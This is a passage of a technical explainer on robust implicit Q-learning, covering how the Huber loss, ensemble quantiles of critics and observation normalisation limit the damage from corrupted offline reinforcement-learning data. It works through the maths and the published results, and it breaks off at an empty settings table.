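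Kurtosis values from different papers may not be directly comparable. He and colleagues report about 0.3 for an IQL policy trained on clean data, but the ratio above can never be less than 1, so they presumably subtracted 3, a common convention that gives the normal distribution a value of 0.

### The loss and its gradient

Let x be the critic's error on one transition, r + γV(s') − Q(s, a), usually called the temporal-difference error. The textbook Huber loss with threshold δ is

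- ½x² if |x| ≤ δ
- δ(|x| − ½δ) if |x| > δ

Ray, a software library for large-scale machine learning, includes this formula and gives a temporal-difference error as its example input. The formula's two pieces have the same value and slope where they meet, at |x| = δ. Robustness comes from the derivative, which equals x inside the threshold and stays at δ or −δ outside it. With δ = 1, an error of 0.5 gives a derivative of 0.5, as it would under the squared loss ½x². An error of 50 gives a derivative of 1 instead of 50, which limits its pull on the critic.

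The RIQL paper uses x²/(2δ) up to the threshold δ and |x| − ½δ beyond it, which is the textbook loss divided by δ. PyTorch calls this version smooth L1. For a given δ, the same estimates minimise both versions because they differ only by a constant factor, but the paper's version caps the gradient at 1 instead of δ. RIQL trains its networks with Adam, which divides each gradient by a running measure of its usual size, so most of this difference cancels. Under plain gradient descent, changing δ in the paper's version would also change the effective learning rate.

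RIQL uses the Huber loss only for the critics. The value network keeps IQL's expectile loss, which does not limit the influence of extreme targets. If a critic produces a wildly inaccurate estimate for a recorded action, that estimate can still pull V(s) toward itself.

### A bounded error instead of an unbounded one

Suppose many transitions record the same action in the same state. A fraction 1 − c of them have the correct target, 0, and a fraction c have an extreme positive target. The Huber estimate m is the point at which the pulls balance. Each extreme target pulls upwards with force δ and each correct one pulls downwards with force m, so

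cδ = (1 − c)m, which gives m = δc/(1 − c).

The formula no longer contains the size of the extreme targets, so for c = 0.3 and δ = 1, the estimate is off by 0.43 however large they are.

| Value of the extreme 30% | Mean | Huber estimate, δ = 1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.43 | 0 |

The bias grows with the corruption rate, from 0.11 at c = 0.1 to 0.82 at c = 0.45. At c = 0.5 the bias reaches δ, and at higher rates the estimate follows the extreme targets, as the median does.

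In practice, correct targets also vary, which makes the bias larger. If the correct 70% follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the Huber estimate with δ = 1 is off by about 0.66. The median is off by 0.57, because having the other 30% all on one side moves the overall median away from the center of the correct targets.

Extreme targets on opposite sides partly cancel. If a fraction u of the targets is extremely high and a fraction d is extremely low, the bias in the simple case is δ(u − d)/(1 − u − d). The bias is zero with 15% on each side and 0.14δ with 20% high and 10% low. Random noise in the next state can produce errors in both directions, but the adversarial test selects next states that lower the reference critic's estimate, so its errors tend to fall on one side. Yang and colleagues' convergence lemma for Huber regression assumes that errors average to zero,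 so it does not cover one-sided errors.

The threshold δ has the same units as the targets, so it should scale by the same factor as the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten without changing δ makes the quadratic zone ten times narrower relative to the data.

### From a small bias to a large one

Bootstrapping turns a small bias at each step into a large one in the value. Suppose every target is too high by b. The value of a state then contains its own bias plus the discounted bias of its successor. If e is the total error, e = b + γe, and so

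e = b/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, a bias of 0.43 per step adds up to 43. Under a squared loss with extreme targets of 100, the bias per step would be 30 and the total 3,000. The cap reduces the total bias by a factor of about 70, but the remaining error is still large compared with a single reward.

A uniform error of 43 does no harm, because if Q(s, a) and V(s) both rise by 43, the advantage and the policy's weights don't change.

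An uneven bias does change the policy. Suppose 30% of one action's records have extremely high targets, while the alternatives' records are intact. The action's value rises by 0.43, so at β = 3 its weight relative to the alternatives is multiplied by e^(3 × 0.43), or about 3.6. If the action also leads into a region where every later step has the same bias, its advantage can grow by more than 40, and its weight reaches IQL's cap of 100.

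Episode endings also make the bias uneven, because in Hopper and Walker2d an episode stops when the robot falls. With a bias of −0.43 per step, the value estimate drops by about 43 for a state with a long future ahead but by only about 4 for a state ten steps before a fall. Falling therefore looks about 39 points better, relative to continuing, than it is. An equal bias at every step is harmless only when the remaining episodes are about equally long.

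The standard tests corrupt data at a similar rate across all actions and regions, but real faults often cluster in one robot, one week or one part of the workspace. The share of suspect records in the worst region matters more than the overall share, so it is worth checking for such clusters before relying on a Huber loss.

### Flipped rewards

The adversarial reward test allows an exact comparison of the three kinds of average. Replacing r with −εr at rate c multiplies the mean recorded reward by 1 − c(1 + ε). At c = 0.3, this multiplier is 0.4 for ε = 1, as before, and only 0.1 for ε = 2. The median remains r for any ε as long as c is below one half.

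The Huber estimate lies between the two, at a point that depends on the size of the reward. If (1 − c)(1 + ε)|r| ≤ δ, both the true and the flipped reward are within δ of the estimate, so the loss is quadratic and the estimate is the mean. For larger rewards, the estimate is r moved towards zero by δc/(1 − c). With c = 0.3 and δ = 1, the estimates are as follows.

| True reward | ε | Mean | Huber estimate | Median |
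|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.20 | 2.57 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.30 | 2.57 | 3 |

The Huber loss removes nearly all the damage from flipped rewards when the rewards are 3, but it barely helps when they are 0.5, because the flipped reward is then too close to the true one to count as extreme.

The smaller mean reward also reduces the extra weight IQL gives to good actions. All advantages shrink by the same factor, which has the same effect on the weights as shrinking β by that factor. With the usual β = 3, the effective value is 1.2 at ε = 1 and 0.3 at ε = 2. Since β = 0 is plain cloning, IQL with a squared loss should do little better than cloning at ε = 2.

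The tests of Yang and colleagues fit this prediction well.

| Task | ε | Behaviour cloning | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 1 | 16.0 | 73.5 | 85.0 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 16.0 | 22.9 | 81.1 |
| Hopper | 1 | 19.5 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Hopper | 2 | 19.5 | 24.7 | 35.5 |

At ε = 2, IQL falls to within seven points of cloning on both tasks. RIQL's score hardly changes on Walker2d under the stronger corruption, as expected from the calculation for larger rewards, but it drops by nearly half on Hopper, which the calculation does not explain. These scores also reflect RIQL's other two defences, so they are only indirect evidence for the account of the Huber loss.

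### When no state appears twice

These calculations assume many records of the same action in the same state. In continuous data, the critic network averages targets only by generalising across similar records.

The choice of loss matters only when the network cannot match every target exactly. If it can, the error x is zero on every transition, so the squared loss and the Huber loss are both zero, and the critic reproduces the false targets in full.

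RIQL's critics have two hidden layers of 256 units. With HalfCheetah's 17 state and 6 action dimensions, each critic has about 72,000 adjustable parameters for 202,000 transitions, so matching all the targets would be difficult. But training draws 256 transitions at each of three million steps, so the average HalfCheetah record comes up about 3,800 times and the network has many chances to fit individual false targets. The Huber loss limits this because a false record far from its neighbours pulls no harder than one just outside the threshold. It could still be less effective with a much larger critic, and the results from these small networks don't rule that out.

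Because the critic generalises from neighbouring records, the local corruption rate also matters. An overall rate of 30% is well below the breaking point of one half, but the rate varies across the dataset. If the critic effectively averages over ten similar records, false ones form a majority in about 5% of these groups, compared with about 22% if it averages over three. Where false records form a majority, the estimate follows their targets despite the cap. Sparse regions, which have fewer similar records to average over, are therefore the most vulnerable, even when the corruption is random.

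### Which way to turn δ

The RIQL paper contradicts itself about the meaning of δ. In its equation, the loss is quadratic for |x| ≤ δ, so a small δ makes the loss close to absolute error. But the appendix on hyperparameters says that as δ approaches 0, the boundary moves away from the origin and the loss becomes similar to squared error, and it describes a δ of 3 as close to absolute error. Someone who copies a published δ into a standard Huber function to make the loss more robust could therefore make it less robust.

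The equation matches the standard definition, and He and colleagues reprint it unchanged. The README that Yang and colleagues published with their code has instructions for running the experiments but does not define the loss. The definition that counts is in the training script, RIQL.py.

The reported results fit the appendix better than the equation. In a test with mixed corruption, Yang and colleagues found that δ = 0.1 performed most like IQL, which uses squared error. When they corrupted one element at a time, the Huber loss helped more with rewards and next states than with states and actions. For random corruption of the locomotion data, they likewise set δ to 1 or 3 for rewards and next states and to 0.5 or less for states and actions. If the appendix is right, they used the more robust loss where the targets were false and something near squared error where the targets were mostly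 sound, whereas the equation implies they did the reverse, which would be strange.

This evidence is not conclusive. The δ values chosen for the adversarial tests are mostly 1 whichever element is corrupted, and those for AntMaze are mostly 0.5 or less. δ can also affect optimisation for reasons unrelated to outliers.

One possible explanation is that the code uses a parameter inversely related to the threshold. Some object-detection programs, for example, write the smooth L1 loss with a parameter σ and a threshold of 1/σ². The table shows the threshold each published δ would imply.

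| Published δ | Threshold according to the equation | Threshold if it is 1/δ | Threshold if it is 1/δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

In the simple example, when 30% of targets are extreme and on one side, lowering the Huber threshold from 3 to 0.11 reduces the bias from 1.29 to 0.05.

All three readings agree at δ = 1, and Yang and colleagues found this value to be the best or nearly the best under mixed corruption, so it is a sensible starting point if the rewards have a similar scale to theirs. To find out which convention a program uses, one can set δ to 0.1 and evaluate the loss at errors of 2 and 4. If the second result is about twice the first, the loss is linear there and δ works as in the equation. If it is four times the first, the loss is still quadratic and a small δ gives squared error. Reports of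 new experiments should state the threshold in units of the target to avoid ambiguity.

### When the extreme outcome is real

Like the median, the Huber estimate can be far too low for an action with rare but genuine high returns. If an action returns 100 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, its true value is 10, but the Huber estimate with δ = 1 is only 0.11. If the rare outcome is −100 instead, the true value is −10 and the estimate is −0.11. A critic trained this way would assign almost the same value to a safe action and one that causes a disaster one time in ten. In medicine or driving, that mistake could do more harm than the corrupted data would have.

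The locomotion tests can hardly show this drawback because their simulator is almost entirely deterministic. The same action in the same state almost always leads to the same next state, so a target far from its neighbours is probably wrong. These conditions are close to ideal for the Huber loss. A dataset from a process with rare but genuine extremes needs a larger threshold or a way to check the extreme records individually.

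Deep Q-networks, which apply Q-learning with neural networks, have often used the Huber loss, and Yang and colleagues cite *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) as part of that literature. But they also cite *Revisiting Rainbow* (2021), in which Ceron and Castro found that the Huber loss did not outperform squared error on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

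The negative result does not conflict with the gains that Yang and colleagues report, since Ceron and Castro did not add false records. It suggests that whether the Huber loss improves value learning depends on where the extreme targets come from. When the data are trustworthy, there is little reason to expect a gain, and the loss's constant slope for large errors can slow learning. Yang and colleagues also note slow convergence when they describe δ as a compromise between absolute and squared error.

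The Huber loss has nevertheless become a common choice. He and colleagues still built on RIQL and its Huber critics in 2025. A fair test of the Huber loss on a new dataset needs an IQL baseline with its critic loss explicitly set to squared error.

### The quantile Huber loss is a different tool

RIQL combines a Huber loss with a quantile, and the name "quantile Huber loss" sounds like a description of that combination. It belongs to distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only their expected value. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues introduced its quantile-based form in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2018). For a quantile at level p, the loss is

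|p − 1(x < 0)| · H(x)/δ,

where H is the textbook Huber loss and 1(x < 0) equals 1 if the target is below the estimate and 0 otherwise. For small δ, the minimum is close to the p-quantile of the targets. For large δ, the loss is proportional to the expectile loss that IQL uses for V(s), so it forms a bridge between quantiles and expectiles. Distributional methods train many outputs at different levels to describe how much the return of one action can vary.

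Each of RIQL's critics uses the symmetric Huber loss and estimates a single typical value. RIQL then takes a low quantile across their estimates for the same state and action. This quantile reflects disagreement between the critics, unlike a quantile of returns, which reflects variation in outcomes.

Using the quantile Huber loss to reproduce RIQL's low quantile can remove the protection against extreme targets. Suppose someone trains one critic with this loss at p = 0.1, and 30% of the targets are false and extremely low. Targets above the estimate pull with a weight of 0.1, and targets below it with a weight of 0.9. The correct 70% pull the estimate up with a total force of at most 0.07, while the false 30% pull it down with a force of 0.27. The estimate therefore drops to the false targets, however low they are. With the symmetric Huber loss at δ = 1, the same targets would lower each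 critic's estimate by only 0.43.

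## Using a low quantile of several critics to discount doubtful records

The Huber loss limits how far a false target can move a critic, but the policy may still copy the action in a false record. RIQL therefore tries to give doubtful records less influence. It trains several critics and uses a low quantile of their estimates, so the more the critics disagree about a recorded action, the lower the value it receives.

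### The smaller of two critics

This defence extends clipped double Q-learning, which IQL already uses. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, introduced it to reduce overestimation in online agents whose policy maximises a critic. An older remedy, double Q-learning, trains two critics and uses each one to evaluate the actions that the other prefers. It removes the bias only if the two critics make independent errors. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the critics are not fully independent, because they learn from the same stored transitions and appear in each other's targets. They therefore put the smaller estimate in the target:

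y = r + γ · min(Q₁(s', a'), Q₂(s', a')),

where a' is the policy's action in s'. This target is never higher than the usual one with a single critic. It may be too low, but they consider that the lesser problem, since the policy avoids underrated actions. They also describe a side benefit. The expected minimum of two uncertain estimates falls as their variance grows, so the rule favours states whose values are more certain. RIQL relies on this side benefit to penalise corrupted records.

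To test what taking the minimum over critics contributes to IQL, Yang and colleagues trained a single-critic version on corrupted Hopper and Walker2d data. It did notably worse than standard IQL under most kinds of corruption, but better under dynamics corruption. They attribute the general benefit of the minimum to its penalising corrupted records, for which the critics' estimates are more uncertain. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because the minimum also curbs ordinary overestimation, which IQL's high expectile would otherwise pass on to V.

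Under dynamics corruption, taking the minimum of the critics made the values on Hopper increasingly negative. The argument that low estimates do little harm is weaker in IQL, because V(s) summarises the recorded actions in a state whether or not the policy would choose them. If the critics underestimate all of those actions, V(s) falls, which lowers the target for every transition that leads to s.

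A rough calculation shows how this can make the values diverge. If two estimates are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the smaller one is on average about 0.6σ below the mean. With a constant σ, the repeated reductions add up to 0.6σ/(1 − γ), or 60σ at γ = 0.99, which is large but finite. Now suppose instead that σ is always a fraction k of the values' size. Ignoring rewards and the upward pull of the expectile, each round of updates multiplies a negative value by γ(1 + 0.6k). This factor exceeds 1 once k is above 1.7%, so even slight disagreement between the estimates can cause divergence.

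Yang and colleagues attribute the divergence to the heavy-tailed targets that dynamics corruption produces. They observed the divergence in plain IQL, which uses squared error, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it would remain with a Huber loss.

### From the minimum to a quantile

RIQL replaces the two critics with K critics, usually five, and uses the ensemble quantile Q_α instead of the minimum. It sorts the K estimates for one state and action from lowest to highest and takes the value at position α(K − 1) + 1, interpolating linearly if the position falls between two estimates. Suppose five critics give 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, with a mean of 5.2. The last column of the table shows the results if the lowest estimate is −200 instead of 2.

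| α | Position | Calculation | Q_α | Q_α with −200 instead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | lowest estimate | 2 | −200 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 2 + 0.4 × (4 − 2) | 2.8 | −118.4 |
| 0.25 | 2 | second-lowest estimate | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | middle estimate | 5 | 5 |

With K = 2 and α = 0, the rule is the same as clipped double Q-learning. With five critics and α = 0.1, the lowest critic still has 60% of the weight, so a single very low estimate can lower Q_α without limit. The smallest α that gives the lowest critic no weight is 1/(K − 1), which is 0.25 for five critics and 0.5 for three. This may explain why Yang and colleagues recommend a slightly larger α, such as 0.25, when only the dynamics are corrupted, although 0.1 worked best in their tests with mixed corruption.

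If the critics' estimates follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected quantile is approximately m − zσ, where

z = Φ⁻¹( ((1 − α)(K − 1) + 0.625) / (K + 0.25) ).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations above the mean. For five critics, z is 1.18 at α = 0 and 0.50 at α = 0.25. The estimates in the example have a sample standard deviation of 2.59, so the formula gives 2.1 and 3.9, close to the actual quantiles of 2 and 4. The formula applies when the position is a whole number, and the other entries in the next table interpolate between such positions.

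| Number of critics K | z at α = 0 | z at α = 0.1 | z at α = 0.25 | z at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0 |

IQL's minimum of two critics has a z of 0.59, so RIQL with five critics is more pessimistic than IQL at α = 0.1 but slightly less pessimistic at α = 0.25. For random dynamics corruption, Yang and colleagues chose settings with a z of 0.50 on HalfCheetah, 0.43 on Walker2d and 0 on Hopper. These are all below IQL's, so heavier penalties per unit of disagreement can't explain RIQL's large gains over IQL in those tests. On Hopper, where IQL failed almost completely, RIQL used the median of its critics, which applies no systematic penalty.

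A quantile is also more stable than a minimum as the number of critics, K, grows. The expected minimum keeps falling, whereas z at a fixed α levels off at about 0.67 for α = 0.25 and 1.28 for α = 0.1.

### How the penalty reaches the policy

The penalty on a record is the mean of the critics' estimates minus Q_α. Q_α replaces Q both in the loss that trains V and in the policy's weights, exp(β(Q_α − V)). Lower estimates for doubtful actions reduce V(s), which lowers the targets of transitions that lead to s. A lower Q_α also reduces the record's weight when the policy imitates the data. With β = 3 and V held fixed, a penalty of 1 divides the weight by about 20 (e³), and a penalty of 0.5 divides it by about 4.5.

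When two records share a state, V(s) cancels out of the ratio of their weights, so the penalties change that ratio only if they differ. In the earlier example of five actions worth 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, the best action had 83% of the weight. A penalty of 0.5 on that action alone reduces its share to 53%, and a penalty of 1 reduces it to 20%, the same as under behaviour cloning. The weighting therefore protects the policy only if false records receive larger penalties than correct records in similar states.

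Because IQL caps its weights, penalizing a doubtful record may not reduce its weight. At β = 3, every advantage above 1.54 gives the maximum weight of 100, so a false record with an advantage of 5 keeps that weight until the penalty exceeds about 3.5.

The penalty always lowers the estimate, so it increases the error when a false record has already made an action look too bad. Suppose an action is worth 10 and α = 0.1. If a false record leads five critics to estimate 10, 12, 13, 14 and 16, the mean is 3 too high and the quantile is only 0.8 too high. If they estimate 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, the mean is 3 too low and the quantile is 5.2 too low. The adversarial dynamics test selects next states with low values, so the penalty pushes the estimates in the same direction as the attack.

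Yang and colleagues also tested RIQL with the minimum of two critics in place of the quantile. The change mattered more under observation and action corruption than under reward and dynamics corruption. One reason could be that a false state or action makes the recorded state-action pair wrong, so the policy should avoid copying it, whereas a false reward or next state leaves the pair intact, and reducing its weight may discard a good example. Since taking the minimum is also a penalty, the test shows how much the quantile improves on the minimum but not how much a penalty helps compared with none.

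### Do false records make critics disagree?

Yang and colleagues found that the penalty was heavier on the corrupted part of a dataset than on the clean part. They attribute this to greater variance among the critics. The penalty grew when they increased K or reduced α. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* also starts from the premise that corrupted data often produce more uncertainty, but measures that uncertainty by entropy.

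In the normal approximation, each penalty is z times the critics' standard deviation, where z depends on K and α. Changing K or α therefore scales the penalties on false and correct records by the same factor. If the critics disagree equally about both, no choice of K or α will penalize the false records more.

Even if corrupted records receive a higher penalty on average, the penalty can be wrong for many individual records. Suppose that 60% of corrupted records and 30% of correct ones have a penalty above some level. If 30% of the records are corrupted, corrupted records above that level make up 18% of the dataset, and correct ones make up 21%. More than half of the heavily penalised records would then be correct, even though a corrupted record is twice as likely as a correct one to receive a heavy penalty.

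*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence that disagreement is useful despite such mistakes. The paper adds uncertainty weighting to MSG, so that records on which the critics disagree count less in the critics' loss. Across 12 settings with corrupted rewards or dynamics, the average return rose from 1,083.6 to 2,212.8. This gain doesn't show that most of the records given less weight were false, because a method can also benefit from giving less weight to regions with little data.

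### Why the critics may agree on a false record

At each step, RIQL's critics train on the same batch of transitions towards the same targets, r + γV(s'), where V is a single shared value network. Ghasemipour and colleagues define an ordinary ensemble of neural networks as one whose members differ only in their random initial weights. Five critics trained this way therefore do not provide five independent checks of a record.

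If all five critics matched every target exactly, they would give identical estimates for each recorded action, and the penalty would be zero. The critics therefore disagree on recorded data only when they fit the targets imperfectly. When a false target conflicts with the targets of similar records, a critic's estimates fall somewhere between them, and critics with different initial weights may produce different estimates.

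The theory of Ghasemipour and colleagues suggests that this signal may be weak for false rewards. They analysed critics with infinitely wide networks, for which they could write formulas for the mean and spread of the estimates. The recorded rewards appear only in the formula for the mean, while the spread depends on the initial weights and on the states and actions involved. In this idealised case, a false reward shifts all the critics' estimates together and leaves their disagreement unchanged. A false state or action can change the disagreement because it changes the critics' inputs.

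RIQL's networks are small, and it uses a Huber loss rather than the squared error in that analysis, so false rewards may still affect the spread in practice. But the theory fits the finding that the quantile helps more with corrupted observations and actions than with corrupted rewards and dynamics.

Consistent errors are also hard to detect. Suppose a faulty sensor adds 5 to the reward whenever a robot leans left. Similar records then contain the same error and don't conflict, so the critics can all learn the inflated values accurately and produce similar estimates. An annotator with a consistent bias creates the same problem. The standard tests are easier for RIQL because they choose the false records at random, which usually leaves most of each one's neighbours intact. Low disagreement between critics on a real dataset therefore doesn't rule out a large systematic error.

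### The effect of shared targets

The shared value network can also reduce disagreement among the critics when a record's next state is false. Suppose a corrupted next state resembles nothing in the dataset, and five separate value networks might estimate its value as 20, 35, 50, 60 and 85. If each critic used its own value network, the five targets would differ widely, and the critics would disagree somewhat about the value of the recorded action. In RIQL, the single network might output 50, and all five critics would then train towards the same false target.

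A shared pessimistic target can make value estimates too optimistic. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested this with linear critics on small random datasets, and in 221 of 1,000 simulations the intended penalty became a bonus for at least one state-action pair. Their theory rules this out when each critic has its own target.

They also compared shared and separate targets on D4RL's locomotion and AntMaze tasks. On locomotion with four critics, a shared target equal to the mean minus the standard deviation performed worse than a single critic, while a shared minimum did as well as separate targets. With 64 critics, the shared minimum's performance dropped significantly on 7 of 12 locomotion datasets, while separate targets remained stable. Both shared versions failed completely on AntMaze.

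RIQL's targets are also shared and pessimistic, because V learns from Q_α. However, the critics in the MSG experiments evaluated the policy's own actions in the next state, which IQL and RIQL avoid. IQL already shares a target based on the minimum of two critics, and it still performed well on AntMaze. The failure of shared targets in MSG therefore does not directly apply to RIQL. The MSG results are still a reason to be cautious about using far more than five critics, especially with a very small α.

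Letting the critics share layers saves computation but can also hurt performance. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three kinds of ensemble that need less computation, including one in which the critics share every layer except the last. On AntMaze, these ensembles were unreliable and failed under most settings, while fully separate networks succeeded.

### Rare records that are correct

Disagreement can also be high for a correct record that has few similar records in the dataset. In the theory of Ye and colleagues, uncertainty depends on how a record's state and action compare with the others in the dataset, not on the record's reward or next state. In the linear case, the uncertainty is roughly 1/√n, where n is the effective number of similar records. A state-action pair with 100 similar records has an uncertainty of about 0.1, and a pair with four has about 0.5, whether or not the recorded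 reward is correct.

Giving rare records less influence can still be sensible, since a false record does more damage when few correct ones surround it. But if the best behaviour in a dataset is also rare, a strong penalty will push the policy back towards common but mediocre actions. This could matter in AntMaze, where good trajectories are rare. Yang and colleagues never chose α = 0.1 for their 16 AntMaze settings and used the median in half of them, though rare correct records are only one possible reason for those choices.

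Someone with a suspect dataset can test whether disagreement between critics is informative before relying on it. They can alter a small random sample of records to imitate the suspected fault, train the critics, and measure how often a randomly chosen altered record has higher disagreement than a randomly chosen untouched one. A result near 50% means that disagreement does not reveal this kind of fault. The altered sample has to include any pattern in the fault, such as a constant offset or errors confined to one task, because independent noise would make detection look easier than it is. Comparing the altered records with untouched ones from equally sparse regions helps check that the critics are responding to the fault and not just to a shortage of data.

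## Assembling and tuning robust implicit Q-learning

RIQL uses the ensemble quantile and the Huber loss in IQL's three updates and normalises the observations before training. This adds three settings to IQL: the number of critics K, the quantile level α and the Huber threshold δ. The best values depend on how the data is corrupted, which the user often doesn't know.

### Normalising the observations

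RIQL rescales each dimension of the state to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the dataset. Yang and colleagues compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ from the states and next states together:

μ = (1/2N) · Σ (sᵢ + s'ᵢ)

σ² = (1/2N) · Σ [(sᵢ − μ)² + (s'ᵢ − μ)²]

Robust implicit Q-learning then replaces s with (s − μ)/σ and s' with (s' − μ)/σ. Using the same μ and σ for both matters because the value network trains on s, but its values at s' are used as targets. With separate statistics, corruption in only s or only s' would turn the same physical state into two different network inputs. The trained policy also needs μ and σ to normalize observations when deployed.

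Yang and colleagues cite *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) for the finding that normalisation does little on clean data. On corrupted data, it improved plain IQL in most of their tests, with both medium-replay and medium-expert datasets. They suggest that it keeps dimensions with large values from having too much influence. This fits the design of the tests, which scale the noise to each dimension's spread. In raw units, the dimensions with the widest spread receive the largest errors, and a network with unnormalised inputs would respond most to those errors.

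But μ and σ are an ordinary mean and standard deviation, so outliers can move both without limit. The standard tests hardly reveal this weakness, because random observation corruption at c = 0.3 and ε = 1 raises σ by only about 2.5%. A broken sensor can raise σ far more. If it writes 10,000 in 0.1% of the records for a dimension whose true standard deviation is 1, σ rises to about 316. Normalization then shrinks the ordinary variation in that dimension to about 0.003, which the networks can barely detect. With real logs, it is therefore safer to remove physically impossible readings first, or to use the median and interquartile range in place of μ and σ.

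### The training loop

After normalisation, RIQL creates one policy network, one value network and K critics with different random initial weights. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of 256 transitions.
2. For each recorded s and a, sort the K critics' estimates and take the α-quantile, Q_α. Update the value network to minimise |τ − 1(Q_α < V(s))| · (Q_α − V(s))², which moves V(s) towards the τ-expectile of Q_α over the recorded actions.
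3. Compute the target r + γV(s') and update every critic to minimise the Huber loss of r + γV(s') − Q(s, a).
4. Give each record the weight exp(β(Q_α − V(s))) and update the policy to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to these weights.

Yang and colleagues run this loop for three million steps with a learning rate of 0.0003. They use target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the networks that provide stable estimates. Each step moves the copies 0.5% of the way towards the current networks, so the copies take about 140 steps to close half the gap after a sudden change.

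The recorded r and s' appear only in step 3, where the Huber loss limits their influence. The recorded s and a appear in steps 2, 3 and 4, so a false state or action also directly affects the value network and the policy.

### One corrupted transition

Suppose a transition has a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the critic estimates Q(s, a) = 50. If the recorded next state s' is correct and has a value of 50, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If corruption has changed s' into a state unlike any in the dataset, and the value network estimates its value as −200, the target becomes 1 + 0.99 × (−200) = −197.

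The critic's error is 0.5 with the correct next state and −247 with the false one. Under the squared loss ½x², the pull equals the error, so the false record pulls as hard as 494 correct ones. In a batch of 256, it would outweigh the other 255 records even if they all had an error of 0.5 in the opposite direction. Under the Huber loss with δ = 1, the false record's pull is 1, only twice that of a correct record. The Adam optimiser rescales the batch's combined gradient, but it does not change how much each record contributes relative to the others.

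Training samples the record thousands of times, so the value the critic settles on matters most. Suppose the critic averages over ten similar records, nine with the correct target of 50.5 and one with the false target. The table also includes a false next state whose estimated value is too high, at 300, which gives a target of 298. V(s) stays at 50 and β is 3.

| Estimated value of the false next state | Critic loss | Q(s, a) | Advantage | Imitation weight |
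|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the ten is false | Either | 50.50 | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| −200 | Squared | 25.75 | −24.25 | Almost 0 |
| −200 | Huber, δ = 1 | 50.39 | 0.39 | 3.2 |
| 300 | Squared | 75.25 | 25.25 | 100 (the cap) |
| 300 | Huber, δ = 1 | 50.61 | 0.61 | 6.3 |

With squared error and the low false value, the policy imitates none of the ten records, although their states and actions are genuine. With the high false value, it gives all ten the maximum weight, about 22 times the correct weight. The Huber loss keeps the weight within a factor of 1.4 of the correct one in both cases.

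In practice, V(s) would also change. If every recorded action in s lost the same 24.75 points, V(s) would fall by the same amount and the weights in that state would not change. The error would still lower the target of every transition that leads to s by about 24.5.

The ensemble quantile then acts on the error that remains after the Huber loss. Suppose the low false value leads five critics to estimate 49.9, 50.2, 50.4, 50.6 and 50.9. The record gets a weight of 3.3 with the median, 1.8 with α = 0.25 and 1.1 with α = 0.1. The recorded action is genuine here, so the lower weights lose some useful data.

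### What each defence contributes

Yang and colleagues removed one defence at a time and averaged the results over Walker2d and Hopper. With mixed corruption at c = 0.2, every removal lowered the score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most. When they corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states separately, normalisation helped in all four cases. The ensemble quantile helped mainly with corrupted states and actions, and the Huber loss mainly with corrupted rewards and next states.

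The training loop may explain why the last two help against different kinds of corruption. False rewards and next states can enter only through the critics' loss, where the Huber loss is applied. False states and actions also enter the policy update, which the Huber loss doesn't directly protect, but a lower Q_α can reduce the false record's weight there.

These results measure what each defence adds when the other two are present, but removing one may change the best settings for the other two. For example, taking the minimum of several critics can drive values steadily downwards when targets have heavy tails, so a version without the Huber loss may need a higher α. Yang and colleagues do not report retuning the reduced versions. If they didn't, the test could overstate the importance of the missing part. The defences still address different faults, which is a good reason to keep all three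 when the fault is unknown.

### Running time and the form of the policy

The defences add little to the time one run takes. On Hopper, an epoch of 1,000 steps took 9.2 seconds for RIQL and 8.7 for IQL, or about 7.7 and 7.3 hours over the full 3,000 epochs. The same number of epochs would take nearly 12 hours for EDAC, at 14.1 seconds each, and 19 hours for CQL, at 22.8 seconds each.

Tuning takes much longer. Searching all the combinations that Yang and colleagues list would take 24 runs, or about 184 hours, for one dataset and one random seed.

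RIQL can use either the deterministic policy used in the main experiments or the Gaussian policy of the original IQL, which learns a spread for each action dimension that does not depend on the state. Plain IQL is sensitive to this choice, but RIQL worked with either policy under mixed corruption at c = 0.1, and its Gaussian version sometimes scored higher and varied less between runs. Yang and colleagues report that the Gaussian version was more stable and needed less tuning, while a carefully tuned deterministic policy could do better on average at higher corruption rates.

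One possible reason is that the Gaussian loss divides the squared error in each action dimension by twice the learned variance. A dimension with noisy recorded actions gets a larger variance, so its errors count for less. The deterministic loss gives every dimension the same weight. The Gaussian policy looks like the safer choice for someone who cannot measure returns and therefore cannot tune carefully.

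### How the published settings were chosen

Yang and colleagues tried values of 3 and 5 for K; 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 for α; and 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3 for δ. The table gives the values they chose for the main locomotion tests, in the order K, α, δ.

| Task | Corrupted element | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
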